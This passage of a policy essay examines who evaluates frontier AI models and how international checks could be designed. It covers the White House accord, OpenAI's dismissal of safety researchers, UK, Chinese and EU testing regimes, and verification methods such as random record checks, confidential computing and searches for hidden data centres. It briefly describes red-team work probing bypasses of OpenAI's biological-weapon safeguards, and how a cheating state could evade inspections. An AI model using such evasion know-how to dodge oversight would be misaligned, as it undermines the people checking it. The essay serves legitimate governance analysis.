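The rules are also secret. On 4 August the White House went over its framework with the leading companies, and Forlini (2026), in *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework*, reported that the administration had no plans to publish it. Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private*, found that smaller AI companies were unhappy about this. In September a coalition of groups asked the administration to release the framework so that Congress could use it in writing laws. ARI's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026) argued that the public must be able to oversee a government that reviews frontier models.

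The coalition has a strong case. The government has good reason to keep its test questions secret, but it is harder to see the harm in publishing who decides, how long they have, and what happens when a model does badly.

### Certification, and a standards body that the industry would fund

Some of the companies have asked for firmer rules than these. In the summer of 2026, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind made proposals that included compulsory certification of frontier models and an industry-funded standards body.

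A company can now release a model unless someone has both a reason and the power to stop it. Compulsory certification would reverse this default by making the company wait for a certifier's approval. Such a requirement would almost certainly take an act of Congress.

The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, a private body that regulates American stockbrokers, gets its money mainly from the fees and fines they pay. It can expel brokers from the business, and a federal agency supervises it. A similar body for AI could pay higher salaries than the government does and so compete for people who understand the models. But it would depend on a handful of very large companies, and could lose a large share of its income if one withdrew.

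An experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat shows how much it can matter who chooses and pays an inspector. Factories there had to hire private auditors to measure their pollution. For *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (2013), Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan worked with the state regulator to change this arrangement for a random group of factories. The regulator assigned their auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund, and sent a second team to repeat some of the measurements. These auditors were 80% less likely than those hired by the other factories to report falsely that a factory was within the legal limit, and the factories they audited cut their pollution.

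The experiment changed several things at once, so it can't show how much of the improvement came from the method of payment. Measuring smoke is also much easier than measuring what a model can do. Still, the experiment suggests that an industry fund for AI would help most if someone other than the developer chose the auditor. An auditor picked by the developer would still have the same reason to please it.

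Neither certification nor an industry fund would do much for foreign governments unless they had some say in it.

### The White House accord

The administration chose something much lighter. On 29 September 2026 Trump and the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a single page. It contains four "layers of controls and audits", which The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) quotes at length:

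1. Each company monitors what its models can do and whether they behave as intended, during training and in use. It looks especially at cybersecurity and at biological and chemical threats, and makes sure that its models do not hack other systems.
2. A team inside the company checks that these controls work and that any problems are fixed.
3. An "independent external auditor or evaluator" assesses the same controls.
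4. An independent committee of the company's board receives the reports and makes sure that the company deals with what they find.

The accord has no legal force. Trump called it "morally binding" and spoke of "tremendous self-policing", according to AP's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development*. The text says it may make sense to turn the steps into law over time. Robin Jia, a computer scientist at the University of Southern California, told AP he was sceptical of putting so much faith in self-policing. AP also noted that the companies were already doing some of what they promised.

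The third layer comes closest to independent oversight, but it leaves most of the important choices to the companies. Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out that the accord does not set up a common government-appointed auditor or specify a testing method. The outside auditor assesses whether a company's controls work, which is a narrower job than finding out what its models can do. The auditor reports to a committee of the company's board, and none of the four layers requires anyone to publish the report or show it to any government, domestic or foreign.

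On 3 December administration officials met the six companies to set dates. The White House's statement, as quoted in CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026), contains these commitments:

| Deadline | What the companies agreed to do |
|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Form the internal team and hire the external auditor |
| 31 December 2026 | Announce how they will introduce technical controls on their models' behaviour |
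| 31 January 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for their controls |
| 31 January 2027 | "Aim to" have the independent board committee meet to review compliance |

The dates make the accord more concrete, since outsiders can at least ask in January whether a company has hired an auditor. But according to the fuller quotation in Sputnik's *US Tech Companies to Introduce AI Oversight Standards by 2027* (2026), the companies will announce only "a roadmap and timeline" for the technical controls by the end of December, so the controls themselves may come much later. The order of the deadlines is also odd, because auditors need a standard to work from and the companies are to hire them a month before minimum standards are due. Those standards are internal, so they may differ from company to company.

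It is unclear what the government would do if a company missed a deadline. In October Trump put Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, in charge of his Super Intelligence Force, which also includes Vice President Vance and Treasury Secretary Bessent (Carter, 2026, *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton*). The force is due to report on AI's risks and opportunities within 120 days, around the beginning of February 2027. Its main purpose is to make sure that America "continues to lead the World in Super Intelligence" (quoted in Crowell & Moring, 2026, *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord*), so it may be reluctant to embarrass an American company.

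### The dismissals at OpenAI

A few days after signing the accord, OpenAI dismissed Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang, three safety researchers who had worked with outside evaluators. Korbak had been the company's main technical contact with METR during its investigation of the attack on Hugging Face. Balesni had also worked on that investigation, and was trying to get AI companies to keep their models' reasoning readable.

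The three safety researchers OpenAI fired say the company punished them for their safety work. Korbak wrote that OpenAI told him, only verbally, that it fired him over how he had communicated with METR. "To be clear, talking to METR was my job," he added, in a post that appears in The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026). Balesni said that OpenAI had accused him of speaking too much to outside safety organisations and implied that he had leaked its intellectual property, which he denied. According to AP's *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), the three say he removed sensitive details from material before sharing it. All three feared that OpenAI would use the dismissals as an excuse to pull back from METR.

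OpenAI says the three safety researchers it fired had broken "clear policies on handling sensitive information", and that the decision had nothing to do with raising safety concerns. In its statement of 9 October, reprinted in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*, the company mentioned a breach of trust that went beyond what the researchers had described in their public letter, but did not say what the breach was. It added that it was completing contracts with outside safety assessors.

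According to a Wall Street Journal report, carried by Hindustan Times as *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*, OpenAI suspected the three researchers of telling an outside researcher about the internal designs of its models. A week before the dismissals, its security staff asked the three to unlock their personal phones and saw that some had turned on disappearing messages in their chats with that researcher on the messaging app Signal. The three had been warning colleagues that new designs could make models harder to understand and control.

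Nobody outside OpenAI can tell which account is right. Disappearing messages are consistent with a leak, but also with people who thought their employer was watching them. Both accounts could be partly true, since a company can have a legitimate complaint about how someone handled a secret and still be glad to lose a critic.

Outside evaluators can ask for the right records only if they know the records exist, and they often learn this from staff. If employees believe they could lose their jobs for talking to an evaluator, they will say less, and the evaluator may not notice what is missing. OpenAI has not stopped working with METR. It has since said that it ran a pilot in which researchers from METR and Redwood Research, another nonprofit, worked inside the company to assess its safety systems. METR said that OpenAI redacted some of the findings it could share.

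The dispute also concerns model architectures, the designs at issue in the OpenAI case, which companies guard especially closely. Anthropic lets its staff share almost anything with METR's embedded researchers, but not these designs. Evaluators who don't know about a new design can't warn anyone that it will make models harder to monitor.

### British testers and American models

The UK AI Security Institute is a taxpayer-funded government body. The government founded it as the AI Safety Institute in November 2023 and renamed it in February 2025, four months before the United States renamed its own AI Safety Institute. It has no legal power to demand access to models, so it tests unreleased ones by agreement with the companies. It does not certify any model as safe.

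In 2025 the institute looked for ways around the safeguards that stop OpenAI's models from helping people make biological weapons. It sent OpenAI more than a dozen detailed reports on weaknesses, according to the company. OpenAI had given it access that ordinary users do not have, including versions of the model with some protections removed.

Neither the developer nor the American government controls the institute when it tests an American model, so it already does part of what an independent referee would do. The American government has allowed this for years, so its officials evidently do not regard every foreign evaluation of an American model as an attack on sovereignty or an unacceptable risk to secrets. But the two countries are close allies that have shared intelligence since the Second World War, so the example is weak evidence of whether American officials would accept testers from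 a country such as Brazil.

The arrangement is also fragile. The institute needs the developers' goodwill to see their next models, which gives it a reason to soften its criticism of their previous ones. Another American directive like the one in June could suddenly end its access.

### China's filing system

Chinese law gives the government much more power over developers. Since August 2023, a company has had to pass a security assessment and file with the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, before offering the public a generative AI service capable of influencing public opinion. The company tests the model, or pays someone else to, and sends the results to the regulator's provincial office. Before sending the application to the national office, provincial officials check it and can test the model themselves.

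A technical document from February 2024, which later became a national standard, says what the company has to show. It lists 31 risks, from inciting the overthrow of the socialist system to discrimination and the theft of trade secrets. The main tests are:

- The company draws at least 1,000 questions from a bank of at least 2,000, and at least 90% of the answers must be acceptable.
- The model must refuse at least 95% of a sample of questions that it ought to refuse.
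- It must refuse no more than 5% of a sample of questions that it ought to answer.

The last test prevents a company from passing with a model that refuses to discuss anything. These thresholds are clearer than anything in the White House accord, and a company has to meet them before launch. But they mainly measure what a chatbot says. A model capable of breaking into a hospital's network could pass all three, because nobody testing it would have given it the tools to try.

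By the end of March 2025 the regulator had registered 346 services. It publishes their names but not their scores, so a foreign government can learn that a Chinese model passed, but not by how much or which questions the company asked. Registration also does not mean that a model is safe by another country's standards. A model can fail, for example, for criticising the Chinese political system.

### How the European Commission can examine a model

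The European Union can compel a company to open its model to evaluators, including an American or Chinese company that sells in Europe. The AI Office, a part of the European Commission, does this work under Article 92 of the AI Act. The procedure runs roughly as follows:

1. The office needs one of two grounds. Either the documents it has requested from a company are not enough to show whether the company is complying, or it wants to investigate a systemic risk, meaning large-scale harm from one of the most capable models. A warning from the EU's scientific panel of independent experts can prompt such an investigation.
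2. It may first hold a "structured dialogue" with the company about its internal tests and safeguards.
3. It consults a board of representatives from the member states.
4. The Commission can do the evaluation itself or appoint independent experts to do it.
5. It asks the company for access through a programming interface or other technical means, which can include the source code. The request has to give the legal basis, the reasons, a deadline and the possible fines.
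6. If the company refuses, the Commission can fine it up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of €50 billion, the maximum would be €1.5 billion.
7. If the evaluation raises serious and substantiated concern about a systemic risk, the Commission can require the company to reduce the risk. It can also restrict the model, withdraw it from the European market or recall it.

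The Commission has been able to enforce these rules since 2 August 2026. Outsiders cannot easily judge how actively it has done so, because the Act does not require it to announce a structured dialogue or a request for documents. A company may also comply at one of these early stages, and the rules would then have worked without an evaluation.

The Trump administration had opposed European technology rules before these powers took effect. In February 2025 Trump signed a memorandum threatening tariffs on countries that fined or taxed American technology companies in ways he considered unfair. That August he threatened further tariffs and limits on chip exports. In December 2025 the State Department barred Thierry Breton, a former European commissioner who had overseen the EU's digital rules, from entering the United States. These disputes were mostly about social media, competition and digital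 taxes. A fine for refusing an AI evaluation would very probably provoke the same reaction.

Most of the companies were more accommodating than their government. In the summer of 2025, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft signed the EU's voluntary code of practice for complying with its AI Act. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused to sign.

The American objection has some merit, even though a company can escape the Commission's authority by leaving the European market. The model and its source code are usually on computers in the United States, so the Commission would in effect be ordering an American company to open its systems at home. If the Commission demanded access to a model while an American directive barred foreigners from using it, the developer would have to disobey one of the two orders.

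### Who pays, who grants access and who may publish

The table compares the main arrangements.

| Arrangement | Who pays | Who grants access | Who may publish |
|---|---|---|---|
| CAISI | US taxpayers | The developer | CAISI, within its agreements with developers |
| Review under the June order | US taxpayers | The developer | The US government, but the tests are classified |
| Auditors under the accord | Presumably each company, since it hires them | The company | Not specified |
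| METR inside Anthropic | METR, from donations | Anthropic | METR, apart from narrow categories that Anthropic may ask it to remove |
| UK AI Security Institute | British taxpayers | The developer | The institute, within its agreements with developers |
| Chinese filing system | The company and the state | The law requires it | The regulator, which publishes names but not scores |
| EU AI Office | EU taxpayers | The law requires it | The Commission, except for trade secrets |

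On paper, the EU AI Office is the most independent from the companies, because it does not need their money, permission or approval of its findings. But an American official may see it as the arm of a competitor. METR has unusually deep access and broad freedom to publish, but only because Anthropic agreed to both. The auditors under the accord are the least independent, because companies choose them, control what they see, and may well decide who reads the results.

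Public funding does not guarantee independence either. CAISI and the Chinese regulator take no direction from the developers they test, but both answer to governments that want their own country's AI industry to succeed.

### What a foreign government can infer from a result it can't check

In an example with invented numbers, a foreign government thinks there is a 20% chance that a new American model is dangerous, then hears that an American testing body has examined it. An honest tester reports a problem with 80% of dangerous models and, by mistake, with 10% of safe ones. A report of no problem therefore lowers the chance that the model is dangerous from 20% to about 5%, while a report of a problem raises it to 67%.

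If political pressure makes the tester announce a clean result half the time, whatever it finds, a clean result lowers the chance only to about 14%. A bad result still raises it to 67%. The pressure suppresses half of the true alarms and half of the false ones, so the remaining alarms are as reliable as before.

A foreign government can therefore learn much more from a national testing body's criticism of its own country's companies than from its praise. The reverse is true when the body tests a rival country's companies. CAISI's report of weaknesses in DeepSeek's models was what the American government would have liked to hear, so outsiders had reason to want to repeat the tests. They could repeat at least some of them because DeepSeek publishes its weights, whereas nobody can repeat the NSA's classified tests of an unreleased American model.

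A testing body's silence about a model is hard to interpret. The body may have found no problem, or it may have found one that the developer quietly fixed. It may also have had no access to the model, or no permission to publish. Testing bodies could remove some of this doubt, without revealing secrets, by always announcing which models they examined and for how long.

Aviation shows how quickly trust in another country's tests can disappear. For decades, most countries largely relied on the US Federal Aviation Administration to certify American airliners. After two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed, in October 2018 and March 2019, investigations found that the agency had left much of the safety assessment to Boeing's employees. China grounded the aircraft the day after the second crash, European regulators did so the next day, and the US followed a day later. Europe's regulator then did its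 own review and cleared the aircraft two months after the US had. Foreign regulators could do this because they had engineers, test pilots and access to the aircraft, but few governments could do the same for a frontier model.

### The international network of testing bodies

National testing bodies do cooperate. In May 2024 ten governments and the European Union agreed in Seoul to work together on AI safety science, and the International Network of AI Safety Institutes first met in San Francisco that November. Its founding members, which did not include China, were Australia, Canada, the European Commission, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States.

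The network has tested the same models in several countries to find out whether the results agree. In its first exercise, the American, British and Singaporean institutes tested Meta's Llama 3.1 and found that small differences in how they ran a test could change the score. If two countries test different models, a difference in the scores may therefore come from the testing methods rather than the models.

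In a second exercise, which Singapore published in June 2025, the members tested two models in ten languages, including Swahili, Farsi and Telugu. Safeguards tended to be somewhat weaker outside English, and the models were most vulnerable to attempts to trick them into ignoring their rules. The automated scoring made mistakes, so people who spoke the languages had to check it. A third exercise, in July 2025, dealt with agents that might leak private information, commit fraud or attack computer systems.

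Anyone could download the weights of the models in the first two exercises, so the network did not need a company's permission to test them. The exercises were good practice, but they did not show that ten governments could agree on how to test an unreleased frontier model, or that its developer would let them test it.

In December 2025 the members renamed their group the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, and the UK became its coordinator. They dropped the word "safety" from the name, as the British and American institutes had already done. The new name also describes a narrower purpose: to improve the science of testing and leave each government to decide what to do about the results. That may be why the United States could stay in the network while it rejected other international arrangements for AI. Through the network, a Kenyan official can learn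 how to run a reliable test in Swahili, but she still has to wait for an American company to release its model before she can test it.

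## How checks can be designed to meet the objections

Governments have long checked one another's weapons, airlines and banks without taking control of them, and researchers have adapted many of the methods used in those checks to AI. Each method involves a host, the state whose AI is being checked, and a checker, which may be another state or an international body. The methods that work today mostly require a lot of access or trust, while those that would protect secrets better generally need years of development.

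### Tests run by the host in front of observers

The least intrusive design lets the host country run the test itself. Suppose the American and Chinese governments want to know whether a model can break into computer networks. They agree which tools the model may use, how long it gets and what counts as success, and each side writes half of the tasks. American testers then run the American model on American computers while Chinese observers watch. Both governments get the scores, but the observers have no access to the model's weights.

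Letting the host stop the test at any time meets the objection about authority. Preventing either side from choosing the tasks alone also helps with neutrality.

The United States and the Soviet Union did something similar in 1988. Soviet scientists measured an American underground nuclear explosion in Nevada, and American scientists measured a Soviet one in Kazakhstan, each using their own instruments. The experiment helped the two governments agree on how to verify a 1974 treaty limiting the size of such explosions, and the treaty took effect in 1990.

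Unlike an explosion, which shakes the ground whether or not the host is honest, a test score appears on a computer that the host controls. The host could show the observers a weaker model. To prevent this, Scher and Thiergart suggest confirming that the weights under test are the ones the developer trained or released. A digital fingerprint of the weights would do this, but only if the observers can trust the machine that calculates it. The host also sees the observers' tasks when it runs them, so the observers need new tasks for the next visit. They also learn nothing about models that the host doesn't show them.

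### Blind tests by several national bodies

If testing bodies recognise each other's results, a developer does not have to repeat the same test in ten countries. But each country then depends on partners that may be careless or biased. Countries can check their partners by having several of them test the same model without seeing each other's results and, if possible, without knowing who made it.

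The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons sends parts of the same sample to at least two of its laboratories, along with control samples whose contents it already knows. Organisers of AI tests could similarly include a control model with a flaw they had planted. If a testing body missed the flaw, others would know to trust its clean results less.

The overlap between two bodies' findings also gives a rough idea of how many flaws both have missed. Suppose one body finds 20 flaws and another finds 15, with 10 found by both. The second body has found half of the flaws that the first found. If it has also found half of all the flaws, there are about 30 in total, and the two bodies have found 25 of them. The true total is higher if both tend to miss the same flaws.

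Who picks the testers also matters. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) proposes a federal office that would accredit American auditors and assign them to companies, so that companies could not choose their own. Governments could assign testers internationally by drawing lots among accredited national bodies for each new model.

Blind testing is probably the best answer to the objection about neutrality, but it is hard to keep the tests blind. Testers may recognize a Chinese model from its answer to a single question about the Tiananmen Square protests. Using more testing bodies also raises the risk of leaks. If each body has a 2% chance of leaking a secret, the chance that at least one of five will leak it is almost 10%. The design also works only for models that all the bodies can get, which at present are mostly those with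 public weights.

### Certifying governments instead of companies

Robert Trager and colleagues proposed in *International Governance of Civilian AI* (2023) that an international organisation should certify countries. It would judge whether a country's laws and regulators met agreed standards, while the country's own regulators would oversee the companies. Members would ban imports of goods made with AI from uncertified countries.

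Outside checkers could read a country's AI laws, interview its regulators and look at how they enforce the rules. The checkers would then learn little about any particular model. Harack, Trager and colleagues (2025) call this indirect verification in *Verification for International AI Governance*. They expect the country being checked to prefer it because it protects secrets, and the checkers to prefer direct inspection because it gives more reliable information.

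The United States already certifies foreign governments in this way. Its Federal Aviation Administration assesses whether other countries' aviation authorities meet international standards. When the agency downgraded Mexico in May 2021, Mexican airlines could not add routes to the United States until Mexico regained its rating in September 2023. American officials would therefore find it hard to argue that the method violates sovereignty, though they might well object to being assessed themselves.

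Trade penalties worked against Mexico because its airlines needed American passengers. Few countries could afford to refuse all goods made with American or Chinese AI, and either government might retaliate with tariffs. Customs officers would also struggle to enforce a ban, because a car looks the same whichever AI helped to design it. The threat would work better against a small country that tried to attract developers with lax rules. Certification would do little to stop a state with good laws from running a secret laboratory, since even its own regulator might not know about it.

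### Training records and random checks

Shavit (2023), in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, proposed a way to check rules on training after the event. It works roughly like this:

1. Software built into each AI chip occasionally saves a copy of the part of the model in the chip's memory.
2. The developer keeps a record of every training run, including the data, the settings and intermediate versions of the model.
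3. Inspectors choose chips at random and compare the saved copies with the records. To test a record, they and the developer repeat part of the training under secure conditions and see whether it produces the same weights.
4. Governments track new chips from the factory, so that nobody can build up a secret stock.

Inspectors could check whether developers obey a limit on the size of training runs, or a ban on certain kinds of training data, while mostly handling fingerprints of the files instead of the files themselves. Because the checks take place after training, they don't delay a developer that follows the rules, but a forbidden model may already exist by the time anyone finds out about it. The researcher Yonadav Shavit also warned that people can copy a model's weights without leaving a trace.

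Random checks can be powerful even when inspectors see only a tiny part of the records. Suppose 1% of the records at a site hide forbidden work, and an inspector always recognises such a record. One random check has a 99% chance of missing the forbidden work, and *n* checks all miss it with probability 0.99^*n*. The chance that they expose it is therefore

1 − 0.99^*n*

The table gives this chance for different numbers of checks, along with two harder cases.

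| | 150 checks | 300 checks | 3,000 checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% of records hide forbidden work | 78% | 95% | Almost 100% |
| The same, but inspectors recognise only half of the bad records they see | 53% | 78% | Almost 100% |
| 0.1% of records hide forbidden work | 14% | 26% | 95% |

In the earlier game about cheating, checks had to catch about 78% of cheats when undetected cheating was worth 10. At a site where 1% of the records are bad, 150 checks would be just enough to reach that rate. The size of the site hardly matters, so 300 checks work about as well on a million records as on 100,000. This also helps with secrecy, since inspectors would see only 0.03% of the million records.

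However, these calculations don't cover undeclared sites. Inspectors choose records from a list, so they can't choose one that isn't on it. If a state moves all its forbidden work to a hidden site, the share of bad records at its declared sites falls to zero. The chance of exposing the work is then 1 − 1^*n*, which is zero however many checks the inspectors make, so the state would pass just as an honest one would.

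### Checks that reveal only a yes or no

A checker often needs the answer to only one question, such as whether a training run stayed below an agreed limit. Harack (2026), in *AI Verification*, argues that new tools could make AI rules credible without exposing the secrets of states or companies. No existing system is known to do this perfectly, but Harack and colleagues describe a way to come close:

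1. While the host trains a model, equipment in its data centre produces cryptographic commitments, digital fingerprints that hide what is in the files but stop the host from substituting others later.
2. The host sends the files in encrypted form to a second data centre in a neutral country. Both sides have inspected this building and guard it together.
3. Computers there confirm that the files match the commitments and run the checker's tests on them.
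4. Both sides receive the result, and the facility deletes the files.

A check that answers only yes or no gives away at most one bit of information per answer. A model with a trillion weights takes up about 16 trillion bits, so a thousand answers would reveal almost nothing about the weights. But a single answer can still reveal a secret, such as whether the training data includes submarine patrol routes. The host therefore needs some control over what the checker asks, although revealing the questions in advance makes cheating easier. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) suggests a compromise in which the host approves a program that limits what the tests can do, without seeing the tests.

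Some AI chips have a feature called confidential computing, which lets two parties run an agreed program on their combined data without showing it to each other. In a pilot with Anthropic and OpenMined, a nonprofit that develops privacy tools, the UK AI Security Institute has used it to run confidential safety tests. But Baker and colleagues expect hackers could break current versions. A state would also have to trust the chip's maker, and China's dispute with Nvidia over alleged backdoors shows how hard that can be. According to Harack and colleagues, nobody can check the whole structure of a finished advanced chip without destroying it.

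Monitoring equipment can instead go outside the chip, for example on the network cables. This equipment can use simpler chips, which the two sides could make together or inspect more easily. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) describes one such method, which records the traffic between a data centre's AI computers and the outside world. Nuclear inspectors settled for a similar arrangement in Brazil after a dispute in 2004. They could check the uranium and the pipes at an enrichment plant, but Brazil kept the centrifuges out of sight.

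Both versions have trouble with models that use the internet. The equipment can verify what happens inside the data centre, but a model that browses the web can send and receive data through systems nobody has inspected. This is a serious gap, because companies now sell many agents that work online. Purely mathematical proofs would remove the need to trust any equipment, but Shavit judged in 2023 that they were far too slow for training the most advanced models.

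### Declared data centres and hidden ones

Inspectors can check a declared data centre by counting its chips and installing cameras to make sure they stay there. To show what the chips are doing, Scher and Thiergart favour limiting how fast they can exchange data. For example, a group of 128 chips might have fast connections to each other but only a slow one to anything outside the group. The group could answer users' prompts but could not contribute efficiently to a large training run. The host could demonstrate this without letting anyone read its code.

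Finding undeclared sites is much harder. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) conclude in *How to Catch a GPU* that this part of verification is the most likely to fail, because small data centres look like ordinary buildings. In one test, software that searched satellite images found every data centre that used more than 10 megawatts, roughly the power needed for 10,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips, but missed all four smaller ones.

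Whether this matters depends on what the agreement forbids. The table combines their findings with a simple calculation of how long a hidden site would need for a forbidden training run. The calculation assumes each chip performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, about 40% of an H100's rated speed.

| Number of H100 chips, or the equivalent | How easy the site is to find | Time for a run of 10²⁴ operations | Time for a run of 10²⁷ operations |
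|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | Fits in a 12-metre container | 10 months | 790 years |
| 1,000 | Has cooling equipment like a hospital's or a hotel's | 1 month | 79 years |
| 10,000 | Usually visible to satellites, unless the owner disguises it | 3 days | 8 years |
| 100,000 | Difficult to hide, but not impossible | 7 hours | 10 months |

The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues would ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations, but a state could carry out such a run in a month in a building that satellites would not identify. Two other proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compare would set the limit at 10²⁷. Breaking that limit would require a huge site or many small ones working together. But limits on computing power go out of date, and lowering the 10²⁷ limit would make violations easier to hide.

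It would help to know where all the chips are. Koopmanschap and Barten use a count of 20.2 million leading AI chips worldwide, of which researchers have traced 15.7 million to the companies that own them. Koopmanschap and Barten think most of the others are traceable too, which would leave about a million untraced. That is a rough upper limit on any hidden stock, but it is not evidence that one exists. New chips are easier to follow, because one company makes almost all of the most advanced ones and only three make the memory they need. If governments tracked every new chip, they would have to search for hidden ones only once, when the agreement began.

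Reports from insiders may be the best way to find small sites. If 50 people know about a hidden data centre and each has a 2% chance of reporting it in a given year, the chance that at least one does is 64%. With only five people, it falls to 10%.

Baker and colleagues point out that a system of checks is only about as strong as its weakest part, because a rational cheat will exploit that part. If random checks catch 95% of violations at declared sites but the chance of finding a hidden site is 15%, a state that wants to cheat will build a hidden site and face a 15% chance of being caught.

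### What is ready now

The next table summarises how soon the main methods could be available, assuming that governments want them and allow the necessary access.

| Method | Estimate |
|---|---|
| Inspectors who count chips at declared sites | Available now, according to Scher and Thiergart |
| Whistleblower programmes and staff interviews | Need little preparation, according to Baker and colleagues, but nobody knows how well they would work |
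| Confidential tests on existing chips | Pilots have taken place, but the chips are probably not secure against a state's hackers |
| Monitoring devices outside the chips | Perhaps only several months to design, build and install some types, according to Harack and colleagues |
| A secure processor fitted next to existing chips | Less than two years to design and test one version, according to Scher and Thiergart |
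| New monitoring features inside the chips | Several years before enough of the new chips are in use |
| A neutral data centre | Building could start now, but some security problems have no publicly known solution |
| Rules on all computing in data centres | Impossible to verify in 2025, but probably possible after five years of serious effort, according to Harack and colleagues |
| Detailed rules on AI weapons | Only limited verification even after five years |

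These are informed guesses, because nobody has built a full system. They also come from a small group of researchers. Scher co-wrote the report by Harack and colleagues, and Miles Brundage worked on both that report and the one by Baker and colleagues, so agreement among these sources is weaker evidence than it seems. Baker and colleagues also warn that an expert could probably get around the technical methods until researchers have made much more progress. Any agreement in the next year or two would therefore have to rely mainly on inspectors, whistleblowers and spies.

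Export controls offer a chance to practise checking, because the United States already wants to know where its exported chips are and who uses them. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) argues that checks developed for this purpose could later support international agreements. One of them is a video tour of a data centre in which an auditor abroad tells the person with the camera where to go. This method is fairly well established but fairly intrusive.

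### One institution or a network

The Call proposes that UN members explore a single international institution. Its main advantage would be giving every member the same evidence. Under looser arrangements, a Kenyan official might have to rely on whatever the British or Americans chose to share. Members could also split the cost of inspectors and a neutral data centre, and would have agreed in advance who settles disputed results. Harack and colleagues take no position on whether such a body is desirable, but they say institutions are particularly valuable for complicated arrangements among three or more states.

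Komaitis supports the Call's demand for independent testing but has doubts about a new central institution. He points to the internet, which no single organisation runs. One body develops technical standards, regional registries manage numerical addresses, and another body coordinates domain names. Internet security developed similarly. After the Morris worm, a self-copying program, disrupted much of the internet in 1988, separate response teams formed in different countries and industries. In 1990 they set up a forum, which still exists, to share what they learned. Brookings' *Network architecture for global AI policy* also argues for several centres that work in parallel. A network would be harder for one government to capture or block, and it could carry on if a member left.

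Supporters of a central institution can reply that the people who ran the internet's networks all wanted to stop the worm. A state that secretly breaks a training limit wants to hide it, and a network of willing partners has no right to enter that state's data centres. Komaitis himself notes that AI is far more concentrated than the internet, and most testing bodies would still need American or Chinese cooperation.

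But a central institution would also need the American and Chinese governments' consent to enter their countries' data centres, and neither has shown any sign of giving it. A network can start with existing testing bodies and produce useful evidence while governments argue about a treaty.

Komaitis has the better case on testing models, because testers can compare results without a central authority. But enforcing a limit on training requires someone with an agreed right to inspect, though not necessarily a global body. Since the early 1990s, Brazil and Argentina have inspected each other's nuclear sites through an agency they run together. The IAEA also inspects both countries. The United States and China could start with similar mutual inspections, although other countries would have little reason to trust the results unless they or an international body could take part.

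### How the designs compare

The table compares how well the six designs meet the four objections. The column on rivals shows how well each design would catch a state that cheats.

| Design | No outside authority | The referee is not neutral | Checks help a rival | Inspectors learn secrets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Host-run tests with observers | Met, because the host stays in charge | Partly met, because both sides write the tasks | Weak, because the host chooses the model | Mostly met, because the weights stay with the host |
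| Blind tests by several bodies | Mostly met if the host consents | Mostly met | Weak, because it covers only the models they receive | Partly met, but more testers mean more possible leaks |
| Certification of states | Partly met: no foreign inspectors enter companies, but trade penalties put pressure on the state | Depends on who certifies | Weak against a secret state laboratory | Mostly met |
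| Training records and random checks | Partly met, because the host must agree to open its records | Mostly met, because chance decides what inspectors see | Strong at declared sites, useless at hidden ones | Mostly met, because inspectors see a small sample |
| Yes-or-no answers | Partly met, because the host must accept monitoring equipment | Mostly met if both sides trust the equipment | Could be strong at declared sites, useless at hidden ones | Met in theory, but current chips may leak |
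| Monitoring of data centres and searches for hidden ones | Not met if inspectors can enter without the host's consent | Partly met if both sides supply inspectors | Strong for large sites, weak for small ones | Poorly met inside data centres, less of a problem with satellites |
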